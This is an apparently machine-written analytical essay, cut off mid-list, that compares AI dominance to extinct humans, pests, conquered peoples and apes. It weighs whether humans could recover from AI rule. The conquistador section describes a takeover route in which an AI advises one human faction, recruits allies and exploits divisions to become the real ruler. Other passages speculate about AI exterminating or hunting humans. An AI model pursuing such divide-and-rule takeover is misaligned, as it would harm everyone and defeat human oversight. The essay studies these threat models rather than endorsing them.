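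### Extinct humans as a reference class

In 2023 a researcher published a collection of reference classes for AI catastrophe, with estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. It included species that died out after humans arrived, but had no separate class for extinct humans. One commenter thought it should, because people facing AI would be more like archaic humans facing sapiens than like mammoths. The commenter thought AI systems would probably compete with people for resources more than people compete with elephants.

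Neanderthals are a useful comparison because they competed with sapiens for food, whereas sapiens hunted mammoths. AI systems that needed land and electricity would likewise compete with people for them. The comparison is weaker on ability. Sapiens and Neanderthals were similar enough that researchers still argue over whether either was more intelligent. A superintelligence would by definition be far more intelligent than people, so in this respect people would be more like the mammoths.

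The researcher largely agreed about the competition but thought the base rate was too unclear to use. He knew of claims that sapiens had wiped out several other human species, but found them plausible only for Neanderthals and, on weaker evidence, *Homo floresiensis*. He did not count groups that disappeared through interbreeding. That left perhaps one species of *Homo* out of about eighteen, or 6 per cent, close to one of his averages for species in general.

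The doubt is reasonable, but the proportion shouldn't be calculated out of all eighteen species. Most of them died out before sapiens had spread beyond Africa, and many before sapiens existed, so including them distorts any estimate of how sapiens affected other humans. The researcher himself pointed out that most of the extinctions happened much earlier than those of the mammoths and other large animals, which is a good reason to leave those species out.

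At least four other kinds of human, all now extinct, were alive in the past 100,000 years: Neanderthals, Denisovans, *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo luzonensis*, a species known from a few bones and teeth in the Philippines. The share of these extinctions caused by *Homo sapiens* could be anywhere from zero to 100 per cent. Better dating might narrow this range, but four cases involving the same expanding species would still be a poor basis for a percentage.

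We can also learn little from these cases about whether AI rule would be permanent. There is no evidence that sapiens ever ruled another human species, so Neanderthals should not count as a dominated group that failed to recover. A Neanderthal band could presumably defend its cave against a sapiens band of the same size, so Neanderthals may have stayed independent until there were too few of them left.

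Neanderthals and other extinct humans are more relevant to whether people could lose their place to AI at all. A small difference in birth rates, density or connections between groups may be enough for one kind of human to replace another, and the neutral model requires no difference in ability. So even if AI systems were only slightly more capable than people, people couldn't assume they were safe. But the second species argument is that the party with superior cognitive abilities gets its way, and the cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance is too uncertain to count as an example.

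## Rats, insects and microbes

The more intelligent species does not always get its way. Nearly everyone wants to be rid of malaria, and the parasite that causes it has no cognitive abilities, yet the disease still kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. People have also fought rats, mosquitoes and harmful bacteria for generations without getting rid of them.

### How pests survive

A female brown rat can breed at about three months old and gives birth to eight or so young after a three-week pregnancy. Light hunting can wipe out large animals that breed slowly, but even heavy killing may fail against rats. If poison kills 90 per cent of a population, the survivors must multiply tenfold to replace the losses:

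years to recover = log(10) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

A population that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year while food lasts, and recovers from a 90 per cent loss in about seven months. Elephants that increase by 3 per cent a year would need 78 years. Real rodents can recover as fast as the first population. Birand, Hay and colleagues (2026) note in *The LAST Mile* that after poisoning kills more than 90 per cent of the animals, the survivors can restore the population within weeks or months.

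Some rats survive because they avoid poison bait, eat too little of it to die, or live where there is none. Others are genetically resistant. Farmers began using warfarin around 1950, and within a decade some Scottish farms had rats that it did not kill. Rats also spread easily in ships and lorries, and can live unnoticed inside walls and sewers.

### Malaria and drug-resistant bacteria

The malaria parasite lives in both mosquitoes and people, so health workers can attack it in either. They spray insecticide and hand out treated bed nets to control mosquitoes, and give patients drugs that kill the parasite. Malaria still killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, most of them African children under five, according to the World Health Organization's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025).

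Both the mosquito and the parasite have evolved resistance. WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026) reports resistance to pyrethroids, the main insecticides on bed nets, in 48 of the 53 countries that supplied data. Partial resistance to artemisinin, the basis of the main treatments, has appeared in four African countries. Some parasites have also lost the gene for the protein that common rapid tests detect, so the tests can miss them. Testing has probably helped these parasites spread, because a patient who tests negative may go untreated.

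Bacteria evolve faster still. Some can divide every 20 minutes, and bacteria can pass genes for drug resistance to unrelated bacteria. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 1.14 million people who died in 2021 would have lived if their infections had not been resistant to drugs. A broader estimate of 4.71 million counts everyone who died of a drug-resistant infection, including those whom a treatable infection would also have killed. The researchers forecast that the two figures will reach 1.91 million and 8.22 million in 2050.

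These estimates rely heavily on modelling, because many countries have few laboratories that can test for resistance, and the estimates may be too low in some places. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* describes a study of 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries, which found that resistance accounted for a far greater share of deaths from severe hospital infections than models had suggested.

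People have still made progress. Naghavi and colleagues found that deaths from resistant infections among children under five fell by more than half between 1990 and 2021, which they link to better prevention of infection. WHO estimates that malaria control has prevented 14 million deaths since 2000, and the number of countries where malaria is endemic has fallen from 108 to 80.

### Australia's rabbits

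In 1859 a settler in Australia released a small group of wild rabbits from Britain. By the late 1940s there were probably hundreds of millions, and they were ruining crops and competing with sheep for grass. Government scientists turned to myxoma virus, which causes only a mild skin growth in its natural South American host but had killed up to 99.8 per cent of the European rabbits infected with it.

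*Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, a review of the virus's evolution, reports that the virus escaped from trial sites in the Murray Valley in December 1950 and spread across south-eastern Australia within months. Floods had allowed mosquitoes, which carry the virus, to breed in country that was normally dry. In some places 99 per cent or more of the rabbits died.

But the virus killed rabbits so quickly that it limited its own spread. Rabbits with the original strain usually died within 13 days, which gave mosquitoes little time to carry the virus from them to other rabbits. Slightly milder strains, which still killed 90 to 95 per cent, left rabbits alive and infectious for 17 to 22 days. Within a few years, strains that killed 70 to 95 per cent were the most common, and they remained so for three decades.

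The rabbits changed too. Near Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers caught rabbits that had never had the disease and infected them with a standard strain in the laboratory. At first 90 per cent died, but after seven yearly outbreaks, 26 per cent of a new generation did.

A simple example shows how resistance can spread so fast. Suppose 1 rabbit in 100 carries a trait that gives it a 70 per cent chance of surviving infection, compared with 10 per cent for the others. Every rabbit catches the disease once a year, and survivors have equal numbers of young, which inherit the trait unchanged. Each outbreak then multiplies the ratio of carriers to other rabbits by seven:

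1:99 → 7:99 → 49:99 → 343:99 → 2,401:99

After four outbreaks, 96 per cent of rabbits carry the trait, and the death rate has fallen from 89 to 32 per cent. Inheritance in real rabbits is more complicated, and nobody knows exactly which genes protect them. In the example, as at Lake Urana, resistance spreads because most rabbits without it die.

The virus then changed again. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* describes strains from the 1990s that destroyed the immune systems of laboratory rabbits. Some of these strains killed faster than the 1950 strain. The researchers interpret this as an adaptation to the resistance that wild rabbits had evolved.

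Australia's rabbits survived, but people kept much of what they had gained. In the early 1990s the population was perhaps 5 per cent of its former size in farming areas and 25 per cent in the dry rangelands. A farmer who loses a twentieth as much grass to rabbits has solved most of the problem, so calling this a human defeat would be misleading.

Humans had less control over the virus in Europe. In June 1952 a French landowner infected two rabbits on his estate, hoping to control the rabbits there. Despite strenuous efforts to stop it, the virus spread across western Europe, killed about 99 per cent of Britain's wild rabbits and ravaged French rabbit farms.

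Australia's other famous campaign against an animal, the 1932 emu cull, is much less informative because it was small, badly planned and not a serious attempt to eliminate the birds. The army sent a few soldiers with two machine guns to shoot emus that were damaging wheat, and withdrew them after they had killed perhaps a thousand.

### Smallpox, rinderpest and island rats

People have driven some dangerous microbes out of nature. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, but vaccinators had stopped its natural spread by 1977. It was vulnerable because it infected only humans, so it could not return from wild animals, and because its rash made patients easy to find. The vaccine also gave long-lasting protection, so health workers could contain each outbreak by vaccinating the people around it. Similar advantages helped vets eliminate rinderpest, a virus that had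 devastated cattle herds in Africa and Asia. International agencies declared the world free of it in 2011.

The known stocks of smallpox virus are now in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, and governments have debated for decades whether to destroy them. The virus once killed millions of people a year, but its survival now depends on human decisions even more than the survival of gorillas does.

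Rats are also vulnerable in some places, such as islands. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,550 attempts to remove invasive vertebrates from 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. The success rate was 88 per cent, excluding unfinished attempts and islands that the animals later reinvaded.

Rats were the targets of 820 of these attempts. People cleared them 545 times and failed 74 times, and in another 135 cases the rats returned. If those returns count as failures, the success rate for rats falls from 88 to 72 per cent. The researchers also note that conservationists tend to underreport failures. Most of the islands were small, and half of the successful rat eradications covered about 10 hectares or less, roughly the area of 14 football pitches.

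### Inability or cost

Some pests survive because people cannot eliminate them, and others because people do not make enough effort. Measles persists mainly for lack of effort, because an effective vaccine has existed since the 1960s. In 2025 the disease still killed about 72,000 people, and 11 countries once declared free of it had large or disruptive outbreaks, according to Africanews' *Measles deaths hit historic low, WHO warns of vaccine gaps* (2026). Only 77 per cent of children worldwide received the second dose.

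Rats probably persist more because of the expense and harm involved in eradicating them than because people are unable to do it. The Canadian province of Alberta has kept rats from establishing themselves since the 1950s by patrolling its eastern border and killing those that arrive. Helicopters can drop poison over an uninhabited island, but no city would accept this because the poison could also harm pets, wildlife and children. Birand and colleagues simulated another approach, in which people follow the poison with releases of genetically modified male mice. In the best case, this cleared a simulated island of 11,000 mice in less than 2.3 years, but nobody has yet bred the mice the method needs.

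Malaria is harder to classify. Governments and donors spent $3.9 billion on it in 2024, less than half of the $9.3 billion target, so they have not tried as hard as they could. In the Greater Mekong region of South-East Asia, cases fell by nearly 90 per cent despite long-standing drug resistance. But resistance makes each further reduction more expensive, and it is uncertain whether money alone could eradicate the disease.

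People cannot eliminate harmful bacteria as a group. Many live harmlessly in the body until they reach a wound or the blood, and humans could not live normally without the helpful bacteria around them. Using fewer antibiotics to slow resistance also has limited benefit. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption*, estimate that 10 per cent less antibiotic use would be associated with 38,000 fewer deaths from resistance a year, or 0.5 per cent of all deaths from bacterial disease.

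A pest that survives because killing it would be too expensive or harmful to people is safe only while that remains true. Many of the harms that restrain people arise because they share an environment with the pest. People will not fill a city with poison gas to kill its rats, because the gas would kill them too. AI systems do not breathe or eat, so a method of killing humans that also ruined the air and the crops might do them very little harm.

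### Persistence without standing

Rats don't depend on human goodwill to survive, and in that respect they are more secure than gorillas. Many pests would have standing if it meant only that a population could survive against a dominant party's wishes. But each rat also has interests in safety and comfort, which the survival of other rats doesn't protect.

Resistance to insecticide, for example, helps a mosquito population survive, but mosquitoes did not choose it as a strategy and cannot decide how to use it. They cannot offer to stay out of towns in exchange for keeping the marshes, or notice that researchers are developing a new insecticide and try to stop them. If people drain a marsh, the mosquitoes there die or move, even if they are resistant to insecticide.

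Harming the dominant party doesn't give a species standing either. Smallpox killed more people than most armies have, but the virus could not use those deaths to win concessions. When people found a way to stop it, it could respond only by mutating, which was not enough.

The more intelligent species therefore does not always get its way, but none of these cases shows a dominated species regaining control of its future. For humans under AI rule, the equivalent of the rats' success would be the survival of scattered groups that the AI systems had failed to find or had not bothered to kill.

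### Whether humans share these traits

Humans lack the pests' greatest advantage, fast breeding. If a disaster killed 90 per cent of the world's 8.3 billion people, the survivors would need 116 years to restore the population at 2 per cent growth a year, which is close to the fastest it has ever grown. The rabbits at Lake Urana became resistant in seven generations, which would take humans about 175 years. In these respects people resemble the large, slow-breeding animals that humans drove to extinction.

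People would also find it hard to hide. They are big and warm, and they need farmland or regular deliveries of food. Rats can hide in cities partly because humans fill cities with grain and rubbish. An economy that AI systems ran for themselves might produce plenty of electricity and waste heat but nothing a person could eat.

Humanity's numbers and wide range are more encouraging. After a 90 per cent loss, 830 million people would remain, about as many as in the mid-eighteenth century, spread across every inhabited continent. A storm or a single outbreak could not wipe them out, though it might wipe out the Tapanuli orangutan. But abundance does not guarantee survival. The Rocky Mountain locust formed swarms of trillions in the 1870s and was extinct by the early twentieth century, probably because settlers had ploughed and irrigated the river valleys where it laid its eggs. Farmers hated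 the locust, but they seem to have wiped it out by accident. People might be similarly vulnerable if nearly all of them depended on a few systems for food and water.

Planning is the clearest difference between humans and pests. People who discover that a food supply is poisoned can warn others the same day, whereas genetic resistance to poison spreads among rats only as the vulnerable ones die. People can also deliberately deter extermination, for example by threatening power lines or data centres, and then offer to stop in return for something they want. Bargaining in this way would move them from merely persisting towards having standing.

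It might also make the AI systems more determined. Humans can leave some rats alive because the survivors will never organise an attack. AI systems could not assume the same of surviving humans, so they might devote far more resources to finding them or preventing them from communicating.

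## Conquered peoples

Conquered humans have often organised against their rulers, which rats don't do against the people who poison them. Conquered peoples also had the same native intelligence as their rulers. Spain conquered Mexico and Britain conquered India because of other advantages, many of which the conquered could later acquire.

### How small forces won in Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan, which Cortés took in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. It had around 10 million people, and he reached its capital, Cuzco, in 1533.

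Cortés owed his victory largely to allies. The city-state of Tlaxcala, which had resisted the Aztecs for decades, fought him when he arrived and then joined him. Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* puts Tlaxcala's contribution at 10,000 to 20,000 warriors. By the siege of Tenochtitlan, Spaniards made up less than 1 per cent of the attackers, the historian Matthew Restall writes in Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021). When the defenders captured and executed 68 Spaniards in late June 1521, tens of thousands of the allies went home, and Cortés evidently could not compel them to stay. They returned in July, once the defenders were losing ground.

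Spain's allies in Mexico did not expect to end up under Spanish rule. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo explains that a dominant city in Mexico usually taxed its subjects and left their politics and religion alone. Tlaxcala's leaders had little reason to think Spain would behave differently, and by the time they learned otherwise, the Aztec army that might have helped them no longer existed.

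Disease helped the Spanish too. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed people on both sides, but the defenders of Tenochtitlan were also starving. In Peru an epidemic had probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac several years before Pizarro arrived. Two of his sons, Huascar and Atahuallpa, then fought a civil war, which Atahuallpa had only just won when the Spanish came.

Pizarro captured Atahuallpa at Cajamarca in November 1532. Covey (2019), in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, describes the capture as an ambush during diplomacy, though popular histories often call it a battle. The Spaniards had offered to fight for Atahuallpa, who came to meet them with an unarmed bodyguard. They hid cavalry in the buildings around the plaza, seized him and massacred his attendants. They already knew the tactic of taking a noble hostage, since Spanish forces had captured the king of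 France in 1525. Atahuallpa paid a ransom of a large room filled with gold and two more filled with silver, but the Spaniards executed him anyway. Covey argues that they knew they had not yet won an empire, and Pizarro immediately chose another Inca prince to rule in Atahuallpa's place.

Steel swords and horses gave the Spaniards a large advantage in open fighting. Their guns were less useful, because each took about two minutes to reload. The Spaniards also had experience from conquering the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done. The Incas had never dealt with invaders from overseas.

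### The conquistadors as precedents for AI takeover

In a 2020 post for AI Impacts, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo used these conquests to argue that, contrary to a common assumption, an AI could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined. His third case was Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against enemies who had more cannon.

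Kokotajlo argues that all three men had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded and quarrelled with their own side. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. Their technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have taken Mexico, so he thinks the Spaniards' diplomacy and strategy must have mattered too. He suggests that if a modest lead in technology, diplomacy and strategy was enough for them, it might be enough for an AI.

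In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo calls military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings allies for the next one. An AI might therefore begin as an adviser to one human faction and help it defeat the others. By the end of the war, the AI could be the real ruler, with the humans who obey it putting down revolts by the rest.

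Historians of the conquest would object to the description of a few hundred Spaniards defeating an empire. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall argues that native people saw the war as a civil war of their own in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary role. Kokotajlo can accept much of this, because recruiting allies is central to his account. But it makes the precedent more conditional, because Cortés succeeded where many people already hated their rulers. An AI would need to find similar divisions among humans, and it probably could.

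Disease is a more serious difficulty for Kokotajlo. According to the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, Restall lists epidemic disease first among five factors that together explain the outcome. Kokotajlo replies that Cortés had got a long way before smallpox arrived, that it also struck his allies, and that Afonso won without any epidemic. The numbers partly support him. Pizarro's men faced an empire with about 60,000 people for each Spaniard, and even if disease had killed nine-tenths of the population, 6,000 would have remained for each. But a society that has lost most of its people may also have lost the officials and commanders who could organise the survivors, so its power could fall by much more than its population. Afonso's example is also limited, because he took ports rather than whole empires.

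Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. They do make it harder to assume that a weak newcomer can't win. But they are precedents only for the start of a conquest, and a small force that wins quickly may not keep what it has won.

### A revolt that failed

In Peru the first great attempt at recovery came within four years, when Manqo Inka, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, turned against them in 1536 and besieged Cuzco. Mikecz (2026), in *Re-Visualizing History*, disputes the old claim that the Incas were slow to adapt to Spanish warfare. Manqo's soldiers dug holes in the streets, flooded them and put up barricades, which forced the cavalry to dismount. In the mountains his armies destroyed four Spanish columns on their way to relieve the city and routed a fifth. Another army then besieged Lima, the colonial capital.

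The Incas learned to beat Spanish horses within a few years, but their revolt still failed. They were divided among themselves, thousands of Andean allies fought beside the Spaniards, and they could not stop Spanish reinforcements from reaching Peru by sea. Manqo eventually withdrew to a remote region, where his successors held out until 1572.

When Spain lost Mexico and Peru in the 1820s, descendants of Spanish settlers led most of the new governments, and the Aztecs and Incas did not regain power. A forecaster who counts fallen empires as recoveries will therefore overestimate how often conquered peoples recover.

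### The Mapuche

The Mapuche of southern Chile resisted the Spanish Empire more successfully than the Incas did. In the early 1550s the conquistador Pedro de Valdivia built forts and towns across their land and forced many Mapuche to work in gold mines. One of his servants was a captured Mapuche boy called Lautaro, who looked after the horses. Lautaro escaped, taught his people what he had learned about Spanish cavalry, and in 1553 led an army that destroyed Valdivia's force and killed him. The Mapuche bred their own horses and became expert riders. By 1558 some of them carried guns.

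The Mapuche had no emperor for the Spaniards to capture. Local chiefs led separate communities and chose a common commander when they went to war, so the death of one leader did not end resistance. In 1598 about 600 warriors ambushed the governor of Chile at Curalaba and killed him and nearly all his men. Within six years, Spain had lost its seven cities south of the Bío Bío river. It later accepted the river as a frontier and negotiated with the Mapuche at regular meetings.

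The Mapuche had partly lost their standing, but they recovered it and kept it for more than 250 years without needing Spanish goodwill. Then, between 1861 and 1883, the Republic of Chile conquered them using railways, the telegraph and repeating rifles. The Mapuche had adopted horses from the Spanish, but an industrial economy was much harder to copy. Mapuche people now vote in Chilean elections but do not govern themselves, and in 2022 Chilean voters rejected a draft constitution that would have created autonomous indigenous territories.

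### The Haitian Revolution

In 1791 about half a million enslaved people worked in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, and outnumbered white colonists by more than ten to one. Slave traders had brought most of them from different parts of Africa, so they were not a conquered nation in the usual sense. Some had fought in African wars before their capture. In August they revolted and burned the sugar plantations of the north.

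From 1793 France was also at war with Spain and Britain, and both invaded the colony. Toussaint Louverture, the most successful rebel commander, first accepted a commission from Spain. French officials needed black soldiers to hold the colony, so they offered freedom. In February 1794 the government in Paris abolished slavery throughout the French empire, and Louverture then changed sides. By 1801 he ruled the whole colony with an army of former slaves trained in European methods.

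Napoleon sent a large expedition in 1802 to restore French control. It captured Louverture by inviting him to a meeting, much as Pizarro had captured Atahuallpa, and Louverture died in a French prison. But this time the resistance had other generals. Some had been serving with the French but deserted when they learned that France was restoring slavery in Guadeloupe. Yellow fever killed thousands of French soldiers, and renewed war with Britain cut off reinforcements. Haiti declared independence on 1 January 1804, less than thirteen years after the rising began.

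Luck clearly mattered, since disease had weakened the conquered peoples in Mexico and Peru, but in Haiti it weakened the French army sent to reconquer the country. Yet yellow fever would not have freed anyone if the former slaves had not already had an army. Haiti's independence was still precarious. In 1825 France sent warships and demanded 150 million francs for the colonists' lost property, which included the people who had freed themselves, and Haiti agreed to pay.

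### Indian independence

In the 1930s, fewer than 200,000 Britons lived in British-ruled India among roughly 350 million people, so the government relied on Indian soldiers, police and clerks. A large rebellion by Indian soldiers had failed in 1857, partly because other Indian soldiers stayed loyal to the British. The later independence movement relied more on law, publicity and non-cooperation. Its best-known leaders, Mohandas Gandhi and Jawaharlal Nehru, had qualified as barristers in London and could argue with British officials in English, using British principles.

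In 1930 Gandhi walked to the coast to make salt in defiance of a government monopoly, and the authorities jailed tens of thousands of people in the campaign that followed. This embarrassed Britain but did not end its rule. In 1942 the government was still strong enough to crush a campaign demanding that it leave at once.

The Second World War changed that. About 2.5 million Indians served in the army, and Britain ended the war owing India more than £1 billion. In February 1946 some 20,000 Indian sailors mutinied, which suggested the government could no longer count on its forces. Britain had neither the money nor much desire to reconquer the country, and it left in August 1947. The partition that created Pakistan killed hundreds of thousands of people and perhaps many more.

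Historians disagree about whether the independence movement or British exhaustion did more to end British rule in India. The answer makes little difference to the question of standing, because even if India won its freedom partly through British goodwill, it then had its own army, civil service and parliament, and no longer needed that goodwill to stay free.

### A people that did not regain self-rule

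The Moriori live on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. Roughly 1,700 of them lived there in 1835, when around 900 Māori arrived from the mainland with guns. At a council, the Moriori decided to keep their traditional law against killing and to offer to share the land. The Māori attacked before the Moriori could make the offer, killed about 300 people and enslaved the rest. The two peoples shared Polynesian ancestors from only a few centuries earlier, so a difference in innate intelligence can't explain the conquest.

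By 1862 only about 100 Moriori were left. They had appealed to the colonial government, and a magistrate freed them in 1863, but in 1870 a court awarded almost all the land to Māori claimants. In 2020 the Moriori signed a settlement with New Zealand's government that included an apology, money and the return of some land, but they have not gained self-rule.

The Moriori had no time to copy their conquerors' weapons and nobody nearby to ask for help. By the time their case received some legal attention, they were too few to press it in any other way. Other small peoples have disappeared, and are easy to leave out of a sample because they have no state today and often left few records.

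### Five routes to recovery

These cases suggest five ways a conquered people can recover. It can copy its rulers' tools, as the Mapuche did. It can make itself indispensable as workers or soldiers. It can exploit divisions among its rulers or find outside allies, as Louverture did when three empires were fighting over one colony. It can make a moral or legal appeal in a language its rulers understand, or it can survive until its rulers grow too weak or poor to continue.

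Tlaxcala relied on both its soldiers' value to Spain and a legal appeal. Its warriors kept fighting for Spain, from Central America to what is now the south-western United States. Its historian Diego Muñoz Camargo sailed to Spain and presented King Philip II with an account of Tlaxcalan loyalty that left out the early battles against the Spanish. According to Oxford University Press, the Tlaxcalans used this record to argue for their semi-autonomy as a recognised "Indian Republic". They had less autonomy than before 1519, but more than most of their neighbours.

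| Route to recovery | Conquered peoples | Apes | Livestock | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the rulers' tools | Mapuche cavalry; Haiti's army | No | No | No |
| Being indispensable | Tlaxcalan warriors; Indian soldiers and clerks | Tourist income in a few parks | Valuable, but unable to bargain | Rarely, and unable to bargain |
| Exploiting divisions or outside allies | Louverture between France, Spain and Britain | No | No | No |
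| Moral and legal appeal | Gandhi and Nehru; Tlaxcala's petition | Only through human advocates | Only through human advocates | Only through human advocates |
| Outlasting the rulers' decline | India after 1945 | Possible, but has not happened | Possible for animals that can live wild | Local gains where people leave |

Animals come closest to being indispensable to those who rule them. Farmers need cattle far more than Britain ever needed any one Indian regiment, but being needed gives a group power only if its members can threaten to withhold what they provide. The Indian sailors who mutinied in 1946 knew that Britain depended on their obedience. A cow that refuses to be milked gains nothing for other cows, and the farmer can sell her for beef.

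Humans also quarrel about animals, for example when farmers and conservationists disagree over wolves. The wolves can't use the quarrel, because they have nothing to offer either side and don't know that it is happening. Animals also can't control the people who make moral appeals for them. A lawyer acting for an ape chooses what to ask for, and the ape can't dismiss her. Conquered peoples often had sympathisers among their rulers, such as the Spanish friar Bartolomé de las Casas, but they could correct those sympathisers, reject their terms or replace them.

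Outlasting human rule is the only route that doesn't require language or planning. If humanity collapsed, gorillas and wolves would probably regain much of their land, as wolves have on a small scale on Europe's abandoned upland farms. But humans as a whole have not declined. Empires fell while other human societies carried on, but animals would have to wait for the entire human species to decline.

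The routes also work better together. India had valuable soldiers and persuasive lawyers at a time when Britain, its ruler, was bankrupt. The Moriori had little except a legal appeal, which they made after most of them were dead. Rulers can use some of these methods too. Spain exploited divisions among the peoples of Mexico and Peru much more successfully than those peoples exploited divisions among the Spaniards.

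### The case for preferring this comparison

One could argue from the table that conquered peoples are a better reference class for AI rule than animals are. Animals lacked nearly all of the five routes to recovery, so their failure to recover is weak evidence about humans, who can speak, organise and learn. People under AI rule would also know that their ancestors had governed themselves, and could teach their children to want the same.

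Such beings may also become harder to rule over time. A gorilla born today knows no more about defeating humans than one born a thousand years ago, but Lautaro needed only a few years in Valdivia's stables to learn something that changed the war. People under AI rule could likewise pass on what they learned about their rulers, and a failed revolt could teach the next generation what to avoid.

This argument is strong as far as human abilities go, but every successful people on the list faced rulers with the same native intelligence, whom they could copy, divide or exhaust. Humans might not be able to do the same to AI systems. Even against other humans, success did not always last. The Mapuche matched Spain for centuries and then lost to an opponent whose technology had improved faster than theirs.

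## Is intelligence the cause of human dominance?

The Chilean soldiers who conquered the Mapuche won with technology that generations of other people had invented and improved. Human power over animals may also come more from accumulated knowledge than from individual brilliance. The first premise of the second species argument is that humans control other animals mainly because of superior cognitive abilities. If accumulated knowledge matters more, that premise is at best incomplete. The comparison with animals applies to AI only if AI systems would have more of whatever gave humans their power.

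### Intelligence without power

Among other animals, greater intelligence does not reliably bring power. Carlsmith gives the example of chimpanzees and mice, and AI Impacts adds that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not clearly dominated them. These examples are weaker than they look, because an elephant would gain nothing by ruling moths. Chimpanzees and leopards are a better test, because leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees, so chimpanzees would be safer without them. But chimpanzees have not wiped out leopards or gained lasting control over them.

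In the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, the original poster uses the leopard as a counterexample to a general rule that the smarter animal wins. Humans may instead have crossed a threshold that no other species has reached. One contributor suggests that this threshold was the ability to make better weapons than other animals have, and another suggests shelter and food storage. On this view, a slightly cleverer chimpanzee gains little, while a species just past the threshold gains enormously. For the comparison with AI to hold, an AI system would then need to be more intelligent than people and also cross a second threshold. The original poster thinks a second threshold could exist but sees no reason to be 90 per cent confident that it does.

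In *Better without AI*, David Chapman argues that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. He attributes the later growth of technology to cultural evolution, and thinks a rise in innate intelligence almost certainly did not cause the industrial revolution.

Chapman is surely right about the industrial revolution, which happened too fast for human brains to have changed much. But he exaggerates how weak earlier people were. People with stone tools had probably helped destroy most of Australia's large mammals by 40,000 years ago, and chimpanzees have never done anything comparable. Still, *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, so people had large brains long before they had much power over other large animals.

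### What "intelligence" means in the argument

In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, the essayist Mike Brock (2026) complains that podcast guests ask listeners to imagine being the animal before anyone has explained what intelligence is. He thinks the argument then slides from being better at a task to being generally smarter, and then to pursuing a future of one's own choosing. The gorilla comparison gives listeners "a picture of helplessness" but doesn't show which abilities would give a machine power over people who resisted it.

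Some writers do define intelligence, but in different ways. As Brock notes, the AI researcher François Chollet treats it as efficiency in acquiring new skills, while for Bostrom it is roughly the ability to find effective means to an end. For Carlsmith, being more intelligent means being better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. He accepts that this bundles many abilities together, but replies that one house can be better than another even though houses differ in many ways.

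That seems a good answer to the objection that nobody can rank minds. But it doesn't show which of the abilities produces power. A calculator is better at sums than any human, as AI Impacts observes, but it doesn't dominate anyone. Experiments with apes and young children can help identify which abilities matter because they test them separately.

### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children on the same 16 tasks. The children were two and a half, old enough to talk but not yet in school. They should have led by a similar margin on every task if humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, but mainly on the social tasks if humans have a special talent for learning from one another.

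Ten of the tasks concerned the physical world, such as finding a reward after an experimenter hid it under a cup and moved the cups around, or using a stick to get a reward that was out of reach. The other six were social, such as copying the solution to a problem, following someone's gaze and working out what an adult was trying to do. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests over several days.

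| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding what others see and intend | 65% | 40% | 36% |

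The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall, though chimpanzees were better at using a stick as a tool, succeeding 74 per cent of the time to the children's 23 per cent. The widest gap, in the children's favour, was in social learning, where an experimenter demonstrated a simple but not obvious solution.

The results don't settle what is special about humans. The children also did better at three of the four causality tasks, so Herrmann and colleagues allow that humans may be especially good at understanding unseen causes, such as other people's thoughts. Humans also designed and ran the tests, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage, although the researchers found no sign of this in earlier studies that used the same social tasks.

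Other species' scores make it hard to treat the tests as a measure of power. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that 18 macaques and baboons performed largely as apes had. Ravens did too, on a similar set of tests, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. A toddler who outscores a chimpanzee would still lose a fight with one. The children were better at learning what adults knew, which would make them powerful only later and as members of a group.

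### How knowledge accumulates

Social learning leads to cumulative culture when each generation inherits what the last one knew and adds to it. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues tried to observe this process on a small scale. They built a puzzle box with three stages, each of which required the solution to the one before:

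1. Sliding a door released a poor reward, such as a piece of carrot.
2. Pressing a button allowed the door to slide further and released a better one, such as apple.
3. Turning a dial allowed it to slide further still and released the best, such as a grape.

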